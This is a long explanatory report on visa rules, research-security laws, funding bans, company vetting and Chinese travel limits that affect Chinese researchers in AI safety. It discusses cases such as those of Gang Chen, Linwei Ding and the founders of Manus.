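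At the interview, the officer decides whether the applicant qualifies as a temporary visitor, which mostly depends on whether she will go home afterwards. In fiscal 2024, this ground accounted for about 3 million findings of ineligibility against applicants of all nationalities, more than three quarters of the total for temporary visas. A young single student with no job or property is a weak candidate, but a funded doctoral place helps. An applicant who is refused can't appeal but can apply again.

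If the officer believes her, the next concern is technology. American law bars anyone an officer has reason to believe will break export-control law, and her university and subject both raise questions. The officer is likely to send her case to Washington for a security check called Visas Mantis, in which several agencies look for access to sensitive technology. The consulate records the application as refused while the check is under way. Most refusals of this kind are later reversed. In fiscal 2024 officers recorded about 810,000 and reversed about 672,000, although some of the reversals were for applications from earlier years.

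A slow visa check is probably the most likely reason she would miss the Berkeley workshop. An answer in February would come in time, but one in May would come after the workshop. Chodorow says that these checks have at times taken more than a year, and that one client waited eight years. Visas issued after a check are often valid for only a short time, so she may have to go through another check for the next invitation.

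If the Berkeley group then asked her to stay for a semester, she would need a J visa, so the proclamation would apply. Her current university would very likely count as a disqualifying tie. She could hope for an exception on the ground that safety work doesn't help the Chinese military, but she would have no published list of exempt fields to show the officer.

### Moving the conference

Conference organisers can spare participants American security checks by meeting in another country. NeurIPS held its 2025 conference in San Diego, with a second official site in Mexico City. The organisers said they added the second site because attendance had grown and some participants had had trouble getting visas. Chinese authors usually need a visa for Mexico too, but Mexican consulates don't enforce Proclamation 10043 or run Visas Mantis checks.

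The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs another of the large AI conferences, met in Singapore in January 2026, its first annual meeting outside North America. Chinese citizens can visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa, so the Harbin student could have attended without applying for one. Any claim that AAAI moved because of American visas would be a guess, since big conferences choose their venues well in advance and AAAI had other reasons to go to Asia, where a large share of its authors live.

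Holding a conference outside the United States helps researchers who live in China much more than Chinese researchers who live in America. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford who flies to Singapore may need a new visa to return, and could end up like the transport student who finished her course remotely. If NeurIPS had met only in Mexico City, some Chinese students in California would not have attended. Using two sites gives each group one it can reach, but the two groups don't meet.

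### The security case and the cost in talent

The 2020 proclamation describes some Chinese graduate students and postdocs as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property" for their government. The White House said at the time that the theft of American research threatened the country's safety and economy. Neither document gives a number of cases. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told senators that almost every FBI field office had seen people use students and professors to gather information. His testimony indicates how widespread the bureau thought the problem was, but not how many students were involved.

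Chodorow, though a critic of the rules, has seen scientists conceal ties to the Chinese military and get caught by the older security checks. So the danger is real, but those checks assess people individually and don't exclude anyone for where they studied.

In fiscal 2024, consular officers found 136 temporary visa applicants of all nationalities ineligible on grounds of espionage, sabotage, illegal technology transfer or similar activity, about an eighth of the number they refused under entry proclamations. Supporters of Proclamation 10043 would say that it stops people whose intentions no officer could prove in a short interview, while opponents would say that most of the people refused under it are harmless. The published figures fit both views, and the government has released nothing about the refused applicants that would show which is right.

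Denis Simon, writing for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, makes the opposing case. He accepts that intellectual property theft is a problem and wants tight controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. His main evidence is that 83% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. When a consulate refuses a future doctoral student, America therefore usually loses someone who would have stayed to work there. Simon adds that shutting out Chinese students pushes China to train its own researchers faster, which fits the rise in the share of Chinese graduates who work in China.

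Simon's numbers cover all Chinese doctoral graduates. Those from defence universities may go home more often, especially if they hold Chinese government scholarships, which can require two years of work in China afterwards. Officials also refuse only about a thousand people a year under the proclamation, compared with 114,000 Chinese graduate students. So Simon's argument is stronger against broad measures, such as the May 2025 threat or the four-year limit, than against the proclamation. The broad measures worry Chinese applicants in general, including the many whom officials have no security reason to refuse.

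### Britain's certificate

Britain deals with the same worry through the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Foreign postgraduates and researchers who plan to work in a sensitive subject, including parts of computer science, must get a certificate before applying for a visa. Citizens of the US, the EU and several other allied countries are exempt, but Chinese citizens are not.

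Officials assess each applicant individually, along with the research described in the application. Studying at Harbin can count against an applicant, but no published rule automatically bars her for it. Students get the certificate before applying for a visa, so they learn whether the Foreign Office objects to their research before they pay for the visa application. The certificate can still take weeks or months, and a student whose certificate is late can miss the start of term. Someone visiting Britain only to attend a conference normally needs no certificate, so the Harbin student could have attended her workshop more easily in Oxford than in Berkeley.

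## Research-security rules at Western universities since the China Initiative

While visas control which Chinese researchers can enter Western universities, research-security rules apply to people already working there, including professors who have been citizens for decades. The American rules grew out of concerns that the Justice Department first pursued in court through the China Initiative, which it launched in 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Many of the people prosecuted under the initiative were university scientists.

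### The case against Gang Chen

On 14 January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT professor of mechanical engineering who was born in China and became an American citizen in 2000. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors said the Chinese consulate in New York had asked him to serve as an "overseas expert" and that he had not mentioned this when applying for grants. The Tech's *Grant fraud case against mechanical engineering professor Gang Chen dismissed* (2022) lists the charges as wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement in a tax return. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing research to China. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney at the time, told reporters that it was legal to work with foreign researchers but not to lie about it.

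Chen pleaded not guilty. MIT paid his legal fees, and more than 200 of its faculty signed an open letter that disputed the allegations in detail, Chemistry World reports.

The grant allegations depended on materiality, because an omission on a grant form counts as fraud only if it could have influenced the agency's decision to award the money. In January 2022 Lelling's successor, Rachael Rollins, announced that her office had new information on that point and could no longer prove its case (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal*). A judge approved the dismissal on 20 January, a year and six days after the arrest.

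Chen works on nanotechnology and has no particular connection with AI. His case still mattered to Chinese-born scientists in every field, because it showed that a dispute over a form could lead to a year under indictment and a legal bill that few could pay without their university's help.

### The initiative's record

In 2021, MIT Technology Review tried to list every China Initiative case and found 77, with more than 150 defendants. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants lived in China, out of reach of American courts, and other cases were still open.

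The magazine also found that prosecutors had shifted from espionage towards academics who had not declared Chinese posts or money. *科技戰再升級？*, a Taiwanese news report by 陳, cites the Asian American Scholar Forum as saying that the department told each of its 94 district offices to bring at least one or two China cases a year. If this is true, offices without espionage cases had a reason to check academics' grant forms for undeclared ties.

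Some of the university prosecutions succeeded. A month before prosecutors dropped the charges against Chen, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not Chinese, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said it had created a harmful perception of bias, but that he had seen no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice. The department can still bring the same kinds of cases.

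### How scientists reacted

Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9% of their non-Chinese colleagues. Sheehan and Zhuang also spoke to Chinese engineers and researchers who described customs officers confiscating and searching their devices, or those of friends and colleagues.

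*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), a later study by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 65% were worried about their collaborations with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. People who feel threatened may be more likely to answer such a survey, so these shares could be too high. The 61% had also only thought about leaving, and few of the AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed actually left. Fear probably affects whom these scientists work with more than where they live.

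Federally funded papers co-authored by American and Chinese scientists peaked at more than 8,800 in 2018 and had fallen by more than half by 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose figures 陳 cites. The committee's chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, wants that number to be close to zero, so he has little reason to exaggerate the fall. The count covers all sciences, and the pandemic and China's growing research budget must account for part of the decline. Joint US–China papers at NeurIPS held roughly steady between 2024 and 2025, perhaps because companies pay for much of that research.

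### Disclosure, and the case for it

In the week of Chen's arrest, the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which told agencies to protect federally funded research from foreign misuse. The Biden administration kept it and wrote guidance that had agencies collect more information from universities, as Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains. Grant applicants now have to declare any place in a foreign talent programme, as well as foreign posts and money. The guidance also asked agencies to use common forms, which should help professors know what to report.

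Governments use talent programmes to recruit scientists working abroad, often by paying them for a part-time post. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress barred people in "malign" programmes from federal research awards. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) names five Chinese schemes in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, including the Thousand Talents Plan and the Changjiang Scholar professorships. An AI professor in California who spends her summers at a Chinese university on one of these awards must give up either the award or her federal grants. The rule does not affect a professor who only co-writes a paper with a Changjiang Scholar in Beijing, because she isn't in a programme herself.

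Supporters of stricter rules can point to failures of disclosure. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not declared employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and National Science Foundation projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon*. Moolenaar's committee says federal investigators found researchers who took pay from Chinese institutions without telling the agencies that funded them, sometimes over several years and grants. An agency that doesn't know about a second job can't tell whether it is paying for the same work twice. Simon, who opposes broad restrictions on Chinese researchers, also considers undisclosed conflicts a real problem.

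This evidence mostly supports disclosure rules. It is weaker support for banning open research with an entire university, because a joint paper openly lists both institutions. Supporters of bans would answer that collaboration also passes on skills and unpublished ideas. It does, including in safety research, but this is much harder to measure than an undeclared salary.

### Lists of forbidden partners

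The Pentagon has moved from requiring disclosure to banning some collaborations. Since fiscal 2026, it may not fund fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists normally publish, if the project involves collaboration with an institution on its Section 1286 list. The ban covers working with the institution's employees and using its equipment. American export controls exempt fundamental research, so a laboratory could write a paper with Fudan University without breaking any export rule and still make the project ineligible for Pentagon money.

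The July 2026 edition of the Pentagon's list names 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave no evidence against individual institutions when it announced the additions, which included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

The list covers AI safety research unevenly. Peking University, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab are not on it. Tsinghua appears only through its Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Tsinghua computer scientists are therefore allowed partners. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ETO ranks third in the world for safety papers, is listed with "select affiliates". The ten affiliates named do not include its Institute of Automation, where the AI ethics and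 safety researcher Zeng Yi works, but because the academy itself is listed, a cautious university lawyer would probably treat all of it as covered.

Such caution is already common. The University of Illinois told its researchers to use extreme caution even with informal collaborations. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with Chinese research partners. *Pentagon orders 30 universities to scrutinize ties with Chinese research partners*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Fox News for a partial list that includes MIT, Harvard and Berkeley. The audits led to more than 80 terminations or similar actions. The Pentagon says in its release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, that some were "precautionary" and involved institutions not on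 the list. It doesn't say how many, or in which fields.

In October, Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to add 58 more schools and 62 laboratories to its list, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. The schools include Tsinghua, the Chinese university with the most safety papers. If the Pentagon agrees, Pentagon grantees will lose access to Tsinghua.

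The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university computer science, plans a wider ban. Under the policy, announced in July 2026, senior staff on NSF grants may not collaborate on the funded project with organizations on any of twelve federal lists, according to Ohio State University. During the grant, they also may not hold a post at such an organization or accept research support from it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which excerpts a *Science* report, describes the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions.

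The NSF ban was not in force in mid-November 2026. The agency tied the ban's start to new government-wide grant rules, which Congress has stopped the White House budget office from finalising before 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Universities are preparing anyway. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* advises staff to check with the institute before submitting an NSF-funded paper with a co-author from a restricted institution.

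### The SAFE Research Act and its successor

Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, a 2025 amendment to the House's version of the annual defence bill, would have gone much further. It would have denied federal funding to scientists who did joint research, wrote papers or supervised students with people at institutions in China and other "hostile" countries. Work from the previous five years would have counted, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor să interzică colaborările științifice cu China. Cercetătorii se opun*, a Romanian summary of reporting in Science. An American professor could therefore have lost her funding for a NeurIPS paper that was legal when she wrote it.

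Nearly 800 academics signed a letter against the amendment. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, told Science that he relied on Chinese colleagues for computing resources and news of unpublished results. Congress left the amendment out of the final defence act, which became law that December.

A successor, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, was still a proposal in October 2026, according to Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*. It would apply to institutions on government lists rather than to whole countries, so a Peking University group would be off limits only if some agency had listed the university. The lists would include the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department has put BAAI. The text published by the U.S. Congress defines collaboration very broadly, covering visiting appointments, joint supervision and anything else the head of a funding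 agency decides to include.

The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the next Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats are due to take over both chambers then, which may help the universities, but some Democrats also want limits. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, has said the Chinese military must not be able to use American research on "sensitive AI".

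### Closed joint institutes

Congressional pressure has also ended partnerships without any new law. In September 2024, after the House committee questioned the arrangement, Georgia Tech said it would leave the Shenzhen institute it ran with Tianjin University, which was already on the Entity List. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended a partnership of almost twenty years with Shanghai Jiao Tong. Moolenaar had asked it to do so after federal prosecutors charged five students from the joint institute with misleading investigators about a night-time visit to a military training site. Berkeley has also been withdrawing from a Shenzhen institute it set up with Tsinghua.

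These institutes mainly taught engineering, and closing them stopped few safety projects, if any, but it reduces future contacts. A student who spent two years in Shanghai and two in Ann Arbor already had American teachers to write to when applying for a doctorate. *Universities face funding threat as lawmakers target schools* (Creitz, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed bills in May 2026 to cut federal funding for colleges with branch campuses in hostile countries. The bills give other universities a reason not to open such campuses.

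### Canada's policy

Since May 2024, Canada's federal granting agencies have refused to fund any project that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology if anyone working on it is affiliated with or funded by a "named research organization". The government has named more than 100 of these organizations in China, Russia and Iran. The technology list covers AI, including machine learning.

The Canadian rule applies only to current ties. A Harbin graduate who has left the university can work on a federally funded project at Mila in Montreal, whereas her old degree would count against her under the American visa proclamation. The Canadian rule also covers only research that advances a technology, not research that merely uses it. It would not normally cover a study of how schools use chatbots, but it would probably cover a new method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, since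 that advances machine learning even though its purpose is safety.

### Who pays for the safety research

None of these rules exempts AI safety research, so what they allow depends mostly on who funds the work. Suppose a Berkeley professor wants to test how easily language models can be tricked into helping with weapons, and has possible partners at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking University. With Pentagon funding, she can work with Peking University but not Shanghai Jiao Tong. With NSF funding, she can currently work with both if she declares any post or support she receives from them. Once the NSF ban begins, she would have to drop Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Peking University too if it is on any of the twelve lists.

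If a charity pays for the whole project, no funding ban stops a Western researcher from working with a Chinese university, even one on the Department of War's list. The bans also don't affect the many Western safety groups that are non-profits or company teams without federal grants. But a professor with a charity grant for one project often has a Department of War grant for another, and the department warns that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal funding. Her university may therefore advise her to choose an unlisted partner, such as Peking University, or to avoid Chinese partners altogether.

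## Chinese staff at American AI companies

The funding bans mostly don't apply to AI companies, so Chinese researchers on their safety teams work under company security rules instead. Google and OpenAI have reportedly tightened their rules since 2024, when prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while he set up a business in China.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding earned his first degree in Dalian, China, moved to California in 2010 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on the systems that link thousands of chips together to train large AI models. In 2020 he began talking to a Chinese recruiter on WeChat, according to an account of his trial in the business magazine The Wire China. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered him the job of chief technology officer.

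Ding often pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop. In May 2022 he started converting these notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google account. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages. The material dealt with chips and data centres, not safety research. In 2023 Ding left Rongshu, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told Chinese investors that he could copy and improve Google's system. He did not tell Google about either company, and while he was in China an intern swiped his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

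Google's monitoring missed most of this. A Google security employee testified that pasting the text into notes had removed the labels that the company's software looks for. In early December 2023, security staff noticed an upload of 66 files and questioned Ding by video call. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing.

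In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For an espionage conviction, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in August that they had not, and threw out those seven counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. Some of the clearest evidence of a government link came later, when Ding met a state-owned company and applied to a Shanghai talent programme in late 2023.

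On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. The usual range for the offence was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought that too lenient. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which comprised five organisations (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

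Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. His lawyers argued that he had kept notes for his own career. The surviving convictions establish that one employee took many confidential files and went unnoticed for over a year, but they are much weaker evidence of how the Chinese government recruits insiders.

### Anthropic's ownership rule and Yao Shunyu

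Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already barred customers in China. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned by companies based in China or another unsupported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force firms to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also worried that these firms would use Claude to develop rival models. An executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

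The announcement mentions no exception for research. Anthropic's terms would no longer allow a safety team at a Chinese-owned company in Singapore to compare how Claude and a Chinese model refuse dangerous requests, and they never allowed a team in Shanghai to do so.

The rule applies to customers, not employees, but the announcement listed China among "adversarial nations". Fifteen days later Yao Shunyu, a Tsinghua graduate who had joined Anthropic from a physics postdoc at Berkeley, resigned. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", and singles out the phrase "adversarial nations". He says the rest was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he couldn't disclose. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with the phrase too, and he still recommended the company to physicists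 who want to start in AI.

Yao moved to Google DeepMind, another American employer. His work at Anthropic was mostly on making models more capable, so his departure had little direct effect on safety research. (A different Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.) One resignation, with most of the reasons undisclosed, is weak evidence of how other Chinese employees felt. It does show that a company's public language about China can matter to an employee whose own job the policy didn't affect.

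### What is known about staff screening

Most public information about screening comes from two Financial Times reports, both based on unnamed sources. The first, in June 2024, said that Google and OpenAI had begun checking employees and recruits more closely because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised staff. PYMNTS's summary, *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, adds that the venture capital firm Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies it funds to do the same.

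The second, a year later, was about OpenAI alone. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough vetting, and had sped up the changes after DeepSeek released a rival model that January. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, mentions fingerprint checks at its offices. These apply to everyone, but the vetting could single out Chinese staff, depending on what the company asks.

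In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to ask how many Chinese citizens each employs and which jobs, if any, they may not hold. In the letter, printed in Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they also asked how many of these employees have access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The senators wanted answers by late May, but none of the companies appears to have published any.

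### Who may test an unreleased model

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Chip makers and defence firms have dealt with the rule for decades, but AI models complicate it because they can produce controlled information on request.

A Chinese citizen on a safety team might switch off an unreleased model's safeguards to test whether it will help someone build a weapon. If the model's answer contains controlled technical information, her employer may have exported it to China by letting her read it. Some exceptions let companies share controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that no comparable exception covers China. For information under the separate arms-export rules, the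 government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens.

Just Security recommends that companies keep such employees out of some weapons tests but still give them general access to models. It also recommends stricter background checks for more sensitive jobs, with the strictest for the few people who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. Under this approach, a Chinese researcher could do most safety work but not some of the tests that matter most for severe risks.

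Export rules treat green card holders much like citizens, so these limits mainly affect recent graduates and people on work visas. The limits would not have applied to Ding, who had his green card before he uploaded the first file.

The government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its foreign employees, including British as well as Chinese safety researchers, for 18 days, until the department lifted the controls.

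The order concerned only those two models, but the government could issue similar orders for others. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models altogether but dropped the idea after companies objected. In an August letter about the controls, Senator Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, wrote that the administration's actions raised serious concerns about process and transparency. A company that expects another such order has a reason to put American citizens in charge of its safety tests, so that the work can continue if foreign staff lose access.

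### Messages from old classmates

Vetting can also make ordinary friendships look suspicious. Some arms-export rules let companies share technical data with foreign employees after checking them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there and continuing contact with people from those countries. Just Security recommends a similar review for employees who query unreleased models or test models' weapons and hacking capabilities. A Chinese safety researcher who visits her parents every year and stays in touch with her old laboratory in Beijing would have several such contacts to explain.

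Some of Ding's most damaging messages were on WeChat. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal network and invited him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not confidential after a person had left the job. A jury later read the exchange in translation.

A former classmate could easily ask a safety researcher how her company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. If the company has published the method, she can explain it freely. If it hasn't, even a vague answer could break her contract, and she may not remember which details are public. The safest course is to say nothing, and many people probably do that, though nobody seems to have surveyed them. Companies mostly haven't published their rules for such conversations.

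Companies also decide what their staff may publish. Yao writes that "core-research" no longer produces papers, by which he seems to mean work on the leading models. American companies do still publish papers with Chinese institutions. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* cites a count by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI research, of at least 92 important papers that Microsoft has written with Chinese organisations since 2018, and at least 28 that Meta has. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing must account for many of Microsoft's papers, and the counts cover all AI research, not only safety.

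### The risk and the cost of suspicion

There is evidence of attempted theft beyond the Ding case. In 2024 OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had sent its staff malicious software in emails disguised as customer complaints (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's security systems stopped the emails. Metz and Tan also mention a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, but don't say the hacker was Chinese.

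Pressure on employees' families is harder to document. The Grassley and Banks letter cites a 2025 report which found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people abroad, and that those with relatives in China are especially vulnerable. An honest employee could give in to threats against her family, and a background check at hiring would not have predicted it. This is a better argument for monitoring how people use sensitive files than for refusing to hire them.

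Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. In October he told a podcast he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He called for mandatory background checks and possibly limits on hiring foreigners, but the report mentions no evidence for the figure. A month earlier he had told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead with development. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the spying claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

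Even accurate checks would cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose a company has 300 Chinese employees, one of whom plans to steal its secrets, and its checks wrongly flag one in 20 honest employees. They would flag about 15 honest employees, whether or not they caught the thief. The number would be much higher if the checks counted family and friends in China as a warning sign.

Sheehan, who tracked the Chinese researchers of NeurIPS 2019, told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of people are engaged in economic espionage. He finds it hard to imagine that any losses could match what Chinese researchers contribute, which he puts at a quarter to a third of American AI research. His argument is persuasive for thefts like Ding's but less so for model weights, because a company could lose its best model in a single theft, and the work of thousands of honest colleagues would not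 undo that. A company can also guard its weights closely without restricting most of its Chinese staff, since few employees of any nationality need to be able to copy them.

Prospective employees are also affected. At NeurIPS 2025 a Chinese student at the University of Florida told Nikkei Asia that the atmosphere towards China had become tense. A student at Princeton was considering a job at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and had heard a rumour that staff at American companies' Beijing laboratories couldn't use the same cloud services as their colleagues in the United States. The student had not confirmed the rumour but thought that, if it was true, it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company.

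## Chinese limits on travel, funding and foreign partners

Safety researchers in China face restrictions from their own government as well as American ones. China limits who may go abroad, which foreign money its researchers may accept and what data they may send out of the country. Some of these limits are published law. Others, including most of the travel limits on AI staff, are informal, and what is known about them comes from news reports citing unnamed sources.

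### Travel warnings and held passports

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials worried that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, according to the Taipei Times (2025). They also feared that the United States could detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request. GZERO Media (2025) describes these as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, not an official ban. Companies that need those officials' goodwill may still heed the warnings.

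In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. According to NDTV, the aim was to stop them from leaving the country without approval. The Decoder notes that nobody had confirmed whether managers or the government gave the order, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the report.

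By May 2026, Bloomberg had reported similar limits at other private companies, including Alibaba. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers ask top engineers to hand in their passports because their work may give them access to state or commercial secrets, and that company policy and government guidance are hard to tell apart in practice.

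Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's approval even for short trips abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), and officials plan to add more people over time. Beijing has long placed such limits on prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and state-company executives, and has now extended them to the private sector, where many of the best AI engineers work.

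Three news organisations reported these limits separately over a year and a half, so they are probably real, though it is unclear how widely they apply. A DeepSeek employee who tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities would probably know enough secrets to be covered. If so, the people a Western company's safety team would most like to meet are among the least free to travel.

### The Manus founders

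The best-documented exit ban in Chinese AI involves Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research with little supervision. Its parent company began in Beijing in 2022, and the business moved to Singapore in July 2025. According to DW, the move let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and that the start-up would close its operations in China.

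China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with rules on export control, technology trade and Chinese investment abroad. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both men were based in Singapore. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. UDN's *北京干預Meta收購 Manus執行長傳遭陸限制出境*, a Taiwanese report, adds that they could still move freely inside the country. The Financial Times, which broke the story, cited three unnamed people. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says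 It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026).

The government doesn't seem to have published a legal basis for the ban. The most likely one is Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lets central government departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests. According to Fortune (2026), Beijing routinely bars people from leaving if they may come under investigation.

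On 27 April the government used a different power, its security review of foreign investment, to prohibit the sale itself and order the companies to undo it. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the decision is a single sentence that gives no reasons and refers to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that moving a headquarters abroad won't put a business out of the government's reach if its founders or technology came from China.

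Investors including Tencent then bought Manus back from Meta. People with knowledge of the matter told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the limits on both men had ended (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September, so his ban lasted less than seven months. In October the company raised more than $500 million, and a person close to the deal said that Chinese investors now dominated its ownership. In December, the newspaper's column on the case, *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, described the company as settled in Singapore and expressed doubt that another firm would be treated so leniently.

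Manus did no safety research and ran its agent on Western models rather than building its own. Its founders moved a Chinese company abroad and sold it to an American one, which very few academics do. An Asia Society researcher quoted by UDN read the government's review as a signal to AI researchers not to copy them. That would worry the founders of a Chinese safety start-up who hoped to sell to Google, but it should worry a student who co-writes an open paper with Berkeley researchers much less. The case may still unsettle Chinese citizens on Western safety teams, because Xiao and Ji already lived abroad and lost the freedom to leave China when they returned for a meeting.

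### The exit rules of September 2026

Since then the government has added a more specific power to its regulations. State Council Order No. 841 was published on 31 July 2026 and took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the Commerce Ministry and other central departments can bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (translation published by Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026).

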